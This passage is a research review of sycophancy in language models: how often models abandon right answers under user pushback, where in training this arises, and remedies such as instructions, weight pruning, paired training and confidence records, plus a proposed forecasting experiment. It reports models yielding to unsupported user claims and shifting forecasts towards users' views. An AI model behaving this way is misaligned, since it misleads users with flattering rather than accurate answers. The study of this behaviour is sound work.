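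On a question with two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss. Gemma usually followed that adviser anyway, unless Gemma's own confidence was above 77%.

These figures come from a version of the test in which the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. The model was much less likely to change its answer when it could see it. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. This difference vanished when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, so the presence of an answer alone doesn't explain it.

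In an ordinary conversation, a model sees its own answer before the challenge. Seeing the answer raises its confidence too much and the challenge lowers it too much, so the model can overreact to disagreement and still end up overconfident in its first answer. When Gemma was tested this way, it gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence by more than the extra weight lowered it. Its final confidence in its first answer was about 9 percentage points too high on average.

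GPT-4o made both errors too. OpenAI's o1-preview also changed its answer less often when that answer was visible to it, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. The adviser in all these tests was another model, and a user might have more influence.

### Where in training it begins

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards replies that people prefer. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. But preference training comes after at least two other stages: pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies.

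*Don't Blame The Preferences* used a variant of the SycEval test on three small open models, testing the copies saved after each stage of training. These are the regressive rates.

| Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

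These figures are probably shares of the answers that were initially right. If they were shares of all answers, at least 78% of OLMo 3's initial answers would have had to be right before anyone had trained it to answer questions.

Preference training lowered the rate of giving in to pushback in two of the three models and raised it by 3.3 points in the third, so it can't be the main reason these models give in. The high rates after pre-training are harder to interpret because a model at that stage hasn't learned to hold a conversation, and some of its changed answers may be erratic replies unrelated to the user's pushback. The later drops are ambiguous too. Without data on how often the models corrected wrong answers, the drops could just mean that the models changed fewer answers, right or wrong.

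The study also tested whether models agreed with users' opinions and whether they flattered users when giving personal advice. Across all three kinds of test, preference training raised the sycophancy score in only 4 of 9 comparisons. But it may have had an indirect effect, because developers produced much of the fine-tuning data with other language models, which had already been through preference training. In all three models, the preferred replies in the preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

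Laban and colleagues suggest another cause. If users in the training data object mostly when a reply is wrong, a model can learn to change its answer whenever a user objects.

### How the design decides the result

A test that disputes every answer can make pushback look worse than it is in ordinary use, because the challenge gives no information about whether the answer is wrong. Suppose users dispute half of a model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, as in the earlier example. With the rates from Lee's test on MMLU, Qwen3-4B would gain 6.4 points from disputes over 24% of its answers, compared with 5.7 points when the researcher disputed all of them. The model that is right 95% of the time would break even with a correction rate 3.8 times its cave rate, instead of 19 times. This assumes that both rates stay the same when users choose which answers to dispute, which may not be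 true.

The wording of a challenge affects accuracy even when the challenger gives no evidence. In the FlipFlop experiment, "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. Saying that a teacher had called the answer wrong lowered it by about as much as the second wording, and claiming to have a PhD in linguistics lowered it by 18 points.

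A challenger's reasons can help or mislead a model, depending on whether they are good. Fanous and colleagues used four strengths of challenge. The first was a plain contradiction, and *FIGS* points out that each later one repeated the last and added first a claim of expertise, then a justification, then an invented citation. The plain contradiction produced the most progressive changes, and the challenge with the citation produced the most regressive ones. A model that accepts a citation it can't check may be acting reasonably by the warrant standard, but the test counts the change as a failure if the first answer was right.

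The choice of questions can determine whether pushback raises or lowers accuracy, even if a model responds to it in the same way. If a model corrects 40% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones, pushback raises its accuracy by 15 points on questions it gets right half the time, but lowers it by 7.5 points on questions it gets right 95% of the time. Laban and colleagues left out any task on which a model scored less than 5 points above chance, since a change in accuracy there would mostly be noise. That was sensible, but it excluded the tasks where the models had the fewest right answers to lose.

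## Can a model be made to resist unsupported pushback and still accept corrections?

Lee's steering stopped Qwen3-4B from giving in to pushback, but it also stopped the model from making nearly all of its corrections, so accuracy didn't improve. A better target is selectivity, which is how much more readily a model changes its answer in response to a well-supported challenge than to an unsupported one.

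### Does it matter that the claim comes from the user?

If models give in to please the user, a remedy should reduce approval-seeking. Shapira and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence that favoured a wrong option and was attributed to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

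The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They followed a source more often when the researchers said it was more accurate (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user backed one wrong option and a more credible source backed another, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from someone else.

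The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. They used a side task, in which the best choice depended on who would see the reply, to check that the models had understood this instruction. The user's claim changed the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases, so the models don't seem to tailor their answers to whoever is reading. But training on people's approval could still have given them a general habit of agreeing, even when the user won't see the answer.

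### Telling a model to stand firm

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had got wrong, with claims that pointed to the right answer. These questions made up half of the set. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, so a test of sycophancy alone would strongly favour Opus. But Opus adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

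Sonnet therefore distinguished more between the two, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus, although it followed bare opinions much too readily. The rates combine right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell from them which model ended up more accurate. Opus may also have been more confident in its first answers, which would have made it harder to persuade.

Changing the instructions given to a single model avoids that last problem. When the researchers told models not to defer to users, the models deferred less, but they also became less willing to follow credible sources. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two small open models, where the researchers also tried steering. Part of this correlation may be a floor effect. A model that rarely adopts anyone's answer can't fall far on either measure, so the drops would be correlated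 even if the instructions affected each behaviour separately.

Such instructions can also make a model less accurate when nobody has challenged it. One that warned Llama-3.1-8B against being "overly agreeable" cut the model's rate of giving in to pushback from 85% to 25% on one set of questions, but also lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 57% to 36%.

In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested four increasingly insistent instructions to stand firm. Bui works at Google and tested its Gemini models on hard academic questions, with 238 hints that disputed correct answers and 238 that pointed out real mistakes. As the instructions became more insistent, the models rejected more hints of both kinds. Some firmness still helped overall, because the models had been following so many mistaken hints. The strongest instruction raised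 the average of two rates, the share of mistaken hints rejected and the share of valid hints accepted, by 4 to 7 percentage points in all four models.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 replies in which each model had given in to a user and estimated how much less likely those replies would become if they set each of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to zero. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set 1,000 of the billions of others to zero.

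On one set of questions, this "pruning" cut the rate at which Llama gave in to user pushback from 85% to 49%, and Qwen's rate from 38% to 15%. Removing a random set of similar weights changed almost nothing. The pruned models did about as well as before on most general tests.

The researchers chose which weights to prune without using any claims from reliable sources, but pruning also weakened the models' response to those claims. The next table shows, in log odds, how much less each claim moved the model towards the claimed answer after pruning.

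| Claim | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 35% less | 42% less |
| User asserts the right answer | 50% less | 30% less |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 40% less | 36% less |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 53% less | 25% less |

Pruning reduced movement towards wrong answers more than movement towards right ones in Qwen, as a good remedy should, but it did the opposite in Llama.

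Sycophancy and accepting claims from reliable sources share some weights but not all. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the chosen weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama had also been chosen for sycophancy. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy reproduced only 70% of the weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama, so the overlap was a little under half of what would be expected from a single behaviour. Weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped by only about 1%.

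### Training for both

Training a model only to resist pushback can make it reject corrections, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found with Mistral-7B. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of training with training that rewards both resisting unsupported pushback and accepting corrections.

The researchers tested four small open models in two-turn conversations. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the model gave in, they call it "unsupported yielding". If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note supporting the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim. If the model then corrected itself, they call it "rational updating".

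Even before any training, a model that rarely abandoned right answers wasn't always much worse at correcting wrong ones. Qwen3-8B abandoned an average of 17% of its right answers, while the other three models abandoned between 50% and 74%. After a reference note, it corrected 54% of its wrong answers, compared with 60% to 64% for the others.

The researchers then trained each model on pairs of better and worse replies. One set rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, another rewarded correcting a wrong answer after a note, and a third combined the first two. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, with updating measured using reference notes.

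| Questions | Resist only: yielding | Resist only: updating | Both: yielding | Both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist pushback worked well on obscure facts but badly hurt claim checking, where the model largely stopped using the notes. Training it both to resist pushback and to accept corrections prevented that loss, though it made the model yield more on algebra problems.

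Across four models and four sets of questions, training only to resist pushback reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but in 9 of those 12 it worsened at least one of the two measures of updating. The other four cases were all Qwen3-8B, which yielded more on every set of questions after this training. Training models both to resist pushback and to accept corrections reduced yielding and improved both measures of updating in 9 of the 16 cases. That figure slightly understates its success, because Ma and colleagues treat any decline as a trade-off. For example, they include Gemma-3-4B's result on checking claims because one measure of updating fell by half a point, even though yielding fell by 15.4 points.

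The notes always supported the right answer, so a model that copied every note would have scored perfectly on updating. The study therefore doesn't show whether the trained models could reject a misleading note.

Ma and colleagues also looked for the neurons that contributed most to each behaviour. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both, far more than chance would produce. But they measured each behaviour against a run with no second message, so some of the overlap may reflect how a model responds to any follow-up. A neutral second message would have been a better comparison.

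Ma and colleagues tried to separate updating from yielding by steering each model along the direction for one behaviour after subtracting the part it shared with the other. This raised the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gains were small. In its best setting, Llama-3.1-8B kept 5 more of its 53 right answers and corrected 3 more of its 67 wrong ones after a reference note. With so many settings to choose from, the best would probably look good by chance, and they call the work preliminary.

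### Writing down confidence before the complaint

Bui tried to improve selectivity without retraining, using a method called Thinking-in-Bets. Before seeing the user's reply, the model lists the main claims its work depends on, gives each a probability, and notes any evidence, such as a test that its code has passed. After reading the reply, it updates only the claims the reply concerns, and changes its work only where its confidence in a claim has fallen below 50%. If the user names no specific fault and every claim looks strong, the model asks the user what is wrong.

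When models reviewed code, an unsupported complaint lowered their confidence by roughly the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. Recording the claims first cut the share of correct judgements that the models reversed from 12.2% to 0.02%. This reduction is limited evidence of better judgement, because the complaints never identified a failing case and a model that ignored them all would have reached 0%.

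A smaller test on reports and calculations included valid corrections. Five Gemini models each reviewed 15 sound drafts that a user wrongly criticised and 5 flawed drafts that a user rightly criticised.

| Method | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

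This is a clear improvement in selectivity, and the timing of the record seems to matter. But the models may have been able to get most of the benefit without the record. On the 476 academic hints, an instruction to stand firm unless given new evidence brought all four models tested within 3 points of the full method's average score, and three of them within 1 point.

The method did worse on questions from SycEval. Bui reports the cave rate and a score that averages the correction rate with the share of right answers kept, so we can work out the correction rate. The last column of the next table gives the share of first answers that must be right before the method improves accuracy, if users dispute every answer.

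| Gemini model | Cave rate, before and after | Correction rate, before and after | Improves accuracy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17% → 8% | 74% → 63% | 54% |
| 3.5 Flash | 9% → 5% | 64% → 46% | 82% |
| 3.6 Flash | 11% → 6% | 69% → 52% | 77% |
| 3.8 Flash | 13% → 6% | 61% → 55% | 48% |
| 4.0 Argon | 9% → 4% | 44% → 35% | 63% |

With 3.5 Flash, the method stops the model from abandoning 4 of every 100 right answers, but also from correcting about 18 of every 100 wrong ones. It therefore increases the number of right answers only if they initially outnumber wrong ones by more than 4.6 to 1. Signal detection theory gives a similar result. By its usual measure, the ability to tell good challenges from bad improved slightly in three models and worsened slightly in two. The main effect was that all five changed their answers less often.

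Recording claims first lowered pass rates most when the first answers were poor and the user was usually helpful. On a set of financial questions, more than 70% of users' replies to the four Flash models contained useful hints. Recording claims first cut the pass rate of 3.5 Flash-Lite from 66% to 20%, and the other three models' rates by 22 to 32 points, because the models kept bad calculations. Argon started with much better calculations and lost only 2 points.

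Results were also mixed in coding sessions where some complaints were valid and others weren't. The four Flash models together fixed 25 of 45 real bugs without the record and 18 of 46 with it. Writing the record only when the model was unsure helped 3.8 Flash, which fixed 17 of 23 bugs instead of 12, but didn't help the four models overall.

A record can also preserve a mistake. In one session, a model ignored an empty complaint, then copied the complaint into its next record as evidence of a fault. After another complaint, it rewrote its code, which then no longer met five of the six goals it had met before.

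### One mechanism or two?

The pruning experiment is the best evidence that caving and useful updating share a mechanism, because the researchers changed the models directly instead of only observing that the two behaviours were correlated. Lee's results seem to point the other way, since the larger Qwen3 models corrected many more wrong answers when given longer replies, with little or no increase in caving.

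Both findings make sense if a model's response depends partly on how easily it changes its answer and partly on how well it can check that answer. Pruning and instructions to stand firm mostly make the model less likely to change any answer, so they suppress good and bad revisions together. Reasoning can uncover a mistake, which gives the model a reason to change wrong answers but not right ones.

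The studies also measured different kinds of useful updating. Shapira and colleagues mostly tested whether a model would accept a credible source's claim without being given reasons. Ma and colleagues supplied a note that supported the answer. In Lee's test, the user offered neither an answer nor a reason, so the model had to find its own mistake. A model might plausibly use many of the same mechanisms to accept a professor's claim as to accept a user's, but different ones to check its own algebra.

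The models also differed in how much they could reason before answering. Shapira and colleagues asked for only an option letter in their main prompts and in the examples they used for pruning. Lee applied steering, which also suppressed corrections, to models that were answering without reasoning. The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism therefore comes from models that had little chance to tell good challenges from bad ones. The frontier models in Shapira and colleagues' study may have reasoned privately before giving a letter, but the researchers pruned only the two small open models.

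More reasoning probably won't help with every challenge. A model can redo a calculation or test its code, but if a user disputes an obscure date, it may have only its memory to check. Its answer then depends on how much weight it gives the user's claim, and a remedy that makes it give less weight to unsupported claims could easily make it discount good sources too.

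## How do language models revise probability forecasts?

A test that counts only changed answers can miss many cases where a model partly yields to a user. Suppose a model gives an event an 80% chance, a user says 40%, and the model drops to 70%. Its yes-or-no answer is still yes, but its forecast has moved a quarter of the way to the user's. If 80% was right and the user had no information to add, the drop worsens the model's Brier score by 0.01 on average. With probabilities, we can score shifts of any size, whether toward the user's number or away from it.

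Models still forecast less accurately than good human crowds. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), every model's Brier score was 1.61 to 2.64 times that of the Manifold market on the same date.

### Leaning towards the user

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about cheating, includes the closest recent test of whether models yield to a user's view when forecasting. Models estimated the probability of seven events, such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040. In some conversations, the model saw only the question. In others, a user who claimed to work in the field first said she expected or doubted the event. Each model answered every version 100 times.

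The researchers measured each shift as a share of the distance from the starting forecast to 100% for upward shifts, or to 0% for downward shifts. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved 1% to 7% of that distance for a believer and 22% to 34% for a sceptic. A model that started at 40% would rise to between 41% and 44% for the believer and fall to between 26% and 31% for the sceptic. DeepSeek's model moved about half the distance in both directions.

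Phan and colleagues treat any such shift as cheating, which seems too strict, because someone who works in a field may know something about it. The larger response to sceptics could also be reasonable if people are usually optimistic about their own field, because a sceptic's doubt is then more surprising and therefore stronger evidence. The researchers chose these seven questions because models had moved on them in earlier trials, so the results don't show how common the behaviour is. None of the deadlines falls before 2032, so it may be years before anyone can score the forecasts.

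A test needs users on both sides. On another of their questions, models gave lower odds of the AI bubble bursting when the user was about to invest in an AI company. In an earlier trial, every model also lowered its estimate for a user who was betting on a crash, so the investor result alone doesn't show that models were telling the user what he wanted to hear.

Many replies to users contain no number, so Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, had other models estimate the probability that a reader would take from the wording of each message and each reply. They then calculated how much the log odds of the reply changed for each unit of change in the log odds of the user's message. Among current flagship models, this slope across 349 claims ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 0.28 for GLM-5.2. If a model with a slope of 0.28 would give a claim 50% when replying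 to a neutral user, it would give about 40% to a user whose message implied 20% and about 60% to a user whose message implied 80%.

Slopes were higher when the user set a task that took the claim for granted, and Claude Fable 5's rose to 0.19. The sizes of the slopes are less certain than the ranking, because two models wrote the test messages, and in ordinary conversation one model's messages produced slopes 0.08 to 0.22 higher than the other's. The claims were also general, such as that social media makes teenagers anxious, and had no resolution date.

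### Separating the user from the evidence

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to an opinion by comparing how models responded to the user's view and to the same view from someone else. In one of their three tasks, a model read part of a conversation, such as a negotiation, and predicted how it would end. In the other two, it judged whether an action was moral or culturally acceptable.

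For each case, the researchers asked the model for five probabilities: the outcome, a piece of evidence, the outcome given that evidence, the evidence if the outcome is true, and the evidence if it isn't. Bayes' rule then shows whether the model's updated probability fits its other answers. For example, suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40% chance of ending in a deal, and gives a friendly remark a 60% chance if there will be a deal and a 30% chance if there won't. After the remark, its forecast of a deal should be 57%.

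The researchers asked for the updated probability using three prompts. One contained no opinion, one added that a person with a randomly chosen first name believed the outcome would happen, and one replaced that person with "I". The table gives the average shifts in log odds.

| Model | Shift for a named person | Further shift for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
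| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

All six models gave the user's opinion extra weight, and each difference is statistically significant. For a starting forecast of 50%, the extra weight amounts to a further shift of about 2 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 for the smallest Llama model. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user.

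About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift came from being given an opinion, whoever held it, so the model would have looked much more sycophantic than it was without the named person as a comparison. The comparison is imperfect because a user who mentions only one person's view may seem to share it. The size of the measured shifts also depends on how researchers collect answers. Mistral's total shift fell from 0.64 to 0.17 when they sampled five answers to each question instead of one.

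### When yielding reduces the error

Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each updated probability was from the one given by Bayes' rule, and whether the user's opinion increased this error. The opinion clearly or slightly increased the error in three of the six models, reduced it in two, and made almost no difference in Claude Haiku 4.5.

A user's opinion can reduce a model's error if the model would otherwise have updated too little. Suppose the friendly remark should raise the model's forecast to 57% but raises it only to 50%. The user then says he believes there will be a deal, and the forecast rises to 55%. The error has fallen from 7 points to 2, although the model was responding to the user's opinion and had not reconsidered the remark. If the forecast had already been 62%, the same 5-point rise would have taken it to 67% and doubled the error from 5 points to 10.

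When a model's forecast was below the Bayesian answer and the user's view pushed it up, the typical error fell by 9 to 36 points, depending on the model. When the forecast was already too high, the error rose by 3 to 21 points. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result. Raising a forecast that is too high must increase its error, and raising one that is too low reduces its error unless it overshoots badly.

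The benefit also depends on which side the user takes. In these tests the user always predicted that the outcome in question would happen, and the researchers had designed the evidence about conversations to make an outcome more likely. Deferring to the user could therefore partly make up for updating too little on the evidence. If the user in the example had expected no deal and pushed the model from 50% to 45%, its error would have grown to 12 points. Yielding in random directions increases squared error on average, even for a model that updates too little. If the two kinds of user in the example are equally common, the average squared error rises from 49 to 74, and the increase of 25 is the square of the 5-point push.

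This Bayesian standard is rough for two reasons. It accounts for the remark but not the opinion, so it penalizes a model that sensibly gives the opinion a little weight. The models' own answers were also very inconsistent. The typical gap was already 20 to 45 points before anyone offered an opinion, and the user's opinion changed it by at most 6 points.

Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers cut the further shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but it also raised the shift for a named person from −0.04 to 0.66. The model's treatment of the user and of other people became more alike largely because it had begun to defer to other people too.

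### Reasoning that reinforces the first forecast

Models can also revise badly when nobody disagrees with them. *Martingale Score* looks for departures from the martingale property by fitting a straight line to many revisions:

change = a + M × earlier probability

The score, M, is the slope of the change in a forecast against the starting forecast. If M is positive, high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call entrenchment. Suppose a model starts at 20%, 50% and 80% on three questions and, after reasoning, gives 17%, 50% and 83%. The changes are −3, 0 and +3 points, so M is 0.1. A negative M would mean that the forecasts were moving closer together, as the human tournament forecasts did when they drifted back towards 50%.

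The slope, M, doesn't capture every predictable change. If the model had raised all three forecasts by 5 points, M would be zero, and the error would appear in the intercept, a, instead. A study of pushback would need to check both.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Each model reasoned step by step under three conditions: no instructions, a warning to be critical of its own view, and an order to argue only for that view. All 18 slopes were positive, and 15 were statistically significant. The average slope was 0.037 per step of reasoning, so two forecasts that began 60 points apart would be about 2 points further apart after one step.

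When two copies of a model argued opposite sides instead, none of the 18 slopes was significant. But some were larger than the significant slopes from solitary reasoning, so the debate estimates may just have been less precise.

GPT-4o estimated the models' probabilities by reading their reasoning and giving its own estimate after each step. The score therefore depends on GPT-4o's estimates, which may differ from the ones the models themselves would have given. Random errors in the first estimate can't easily explain the positive slopes, since such errors would tend to make high forecasts fall and low ones rise.

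Greater entrenchment went with lower accuracy. Among the models that reasoned step by step, the fitted trend put the Brier score slightly below 0.25 when the slope was zero and above 0.25 when it was 0.04. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so these models had little or no forecasting skill. Forecasters with so little skill usually do worse when they become more confident.

Moving a forecast further from 50% can help when the forecaster is too cautious. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater in *AIA Forecaster*. They found that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% when the right answer is 85%, and that pushing forecasts away from 50% afterwards often made them much more accurate. The Martingale Score would count that correction as entrenchment. A positive slope shows that the revisions were predictable, but we need outcomes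 to tell whether the mistake was in the first forecast or in the revision.

Agents that search for new evidence while forecasting can also become more accurate, or only more confident. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks agents trained in different ways on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. One agent's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 during its research. Another's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. An experiment on pushback has to account for such changes, because a model might have revised its forecast without being challenged.

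### Models that read each other's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested something closer to a real challenge. Models worked in groups of three on 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model gave a forecast, read the other two forecasts and the reasons for them, and forecast again. The researchers told the models not to feel obliged to change their forecasts.

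Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one model. The researchers also summarised forecasters' comments from Metaculus and either gave every model all the summaries or divided them among the three. The table shows the log loss of the group's median forecast, where lower is better.

| Group | Summaries | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
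| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Identical models | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Identical models | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The mixed groups with shared summaries improved by 0.020, or about 4%. On its own, this is modest evidence, because it was one of four comparisons and a standard correction for that would require a p-value below 0.0125. The contrast with groups of identical models makes it more convincing. With shared summaries, the two kinds of group differ by 0.040, about 2.5 times the standard error if we treat their results as independent.

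The study had no group that reconsidered without seeing other forecasts. The identical models also got a second look and didn't improve, so a second look alone probably doesn't explain the gain. This is only partial evidence, because rereading three similar arguments isn't the same as thinking again from scratch.

The published results cover only group medians, so we also don't know which models moved. A mixed group could improve because its less accurate members moved further, as in some human groups, or because one model raised an argument that the others had missed. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that the study didn't measure whether the models made different errors. Pooling information is an unlikely explanation, because the summaries hadn't made even the first forecasts significantly more accurate.

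Alur and colleagues asked a model to study several forecasts of the same event and produce a final one. Its forecast was substantially less accurate than the average of the ones it had read, because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results when they had the model identify what the forecasts disagreed about and search for facts that might settle the disagreement.

### Models that see human forecasts

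*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024), an early experiment, also compared models' revisions with simple averaging. GPT-4 and Claude 2 revised their forecasts after being shown the median human forecast. Both became more accurate, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the revisions, so the models used the human forecast without weighting it as well as they could have.

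Later results are mixed. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave three versions of DeepSeek R1 the current human forecast along with the news, and found that the human forecast did not measurably improve their updates. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models that saw market prices stayed close to them, but were more reluctant to give very high or very low probabilities.

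Staying close to a market price isn't sycophancy if the market is much more accurate than the model, but copying the price exactly would discard any extra information in the model's own forecast. Alur and colleagues' system was less accurate than the market consensus on a set of prediction-market questions. A combination of the two was still more accurate than the consensus alone, so the best weight on the market was high but below 1.

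### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have users dispute a model's probability forecasts on questions that later resolve. CheatBench includes users with opinions but no resolved questions. Schneider and Schramm used resolved questions, but with other models instead of users. An experiment with both users and resolved questions would be fairly inexpensive.

The model would record a probability before it received any objection, as in Bui's method. The researcher would then copy the conversation several times. In one copy, the user would say that the forecast was too low, and in another that it was too high. Every copy would start from the same forecast, which is impossible with people because they remember the previous challenge.

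Pushing a model both ways on every question makes it much easier to measure how much accuracy it loses by yielding. Suppose a model at 40% moves 10 points in whichever direction the user wants. If the user pushes only one way on each question, chosen at random, the researcher needs about 380 questions before the expected Brier loss of 0.01 is twice its standard error. If the researcher averages both versions of each question, the terms that depend on the outcome cancel, and the loss is exactly 0.01 on every question.

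The outcomes matter again if the model moves further in one direction. Suppose its forecast rises from 40% to 42% when a believer challenges it but falls to 29% when a sceptic does. Averaged over the two challenges, its Brier score improves by 0.03 if the event doesn't happen and worsens by 0.06 if it does. Many forecasting questions resolve as no, so this model could appear to benefit from random pushback. Rewording half of the questions so that "yes" means nothing changes would help to expose the bias.

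Random challenges test only whether a model can resist. To test whether it can also learn, a researcher would need challengers of known accuracy and would have to tell the model each one's true accuracy. The questions would need to have resolved after the model's training data ended, and web search would need to be off, so that the model couldn't know the results. To create a challenger who is right 80% of the time, a computer would assign him the correct side of each question with a probability of 80%. His errors would then be independent of the model's, and Bayes' rule would give the right response. These are the right responses for a model whose own forecast is a well-calibrated 40%.

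| Challenger's accuracy | If he expects the event | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 73% | 14% |

A model that moved to 50% or 31% regardless of the challenger's accuracy would be right in the middle row and wrong in the other two. A model's selectivity is the difference between the weight it gives the challenger with 80% accuracy and the weight it gives the one who is guessing. Further copies that attribute the same opinions to a third person, as in BASIL, would show how much of the movement depended on the opinion coming from the user.

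One copy of each conversation should include a request to reconsider that doesn't suggest anything is wrong, and should allow the model the same amount of reasoning as the other copies. Subtracting the change in the forecast in this copy from the change in the challenged copies would leave the effect of the disagreement.

All comparisons should use the same questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that Brier scores aren't comparable between sets of questions with different base rates, and recommends reporting the log score and calibration as well.
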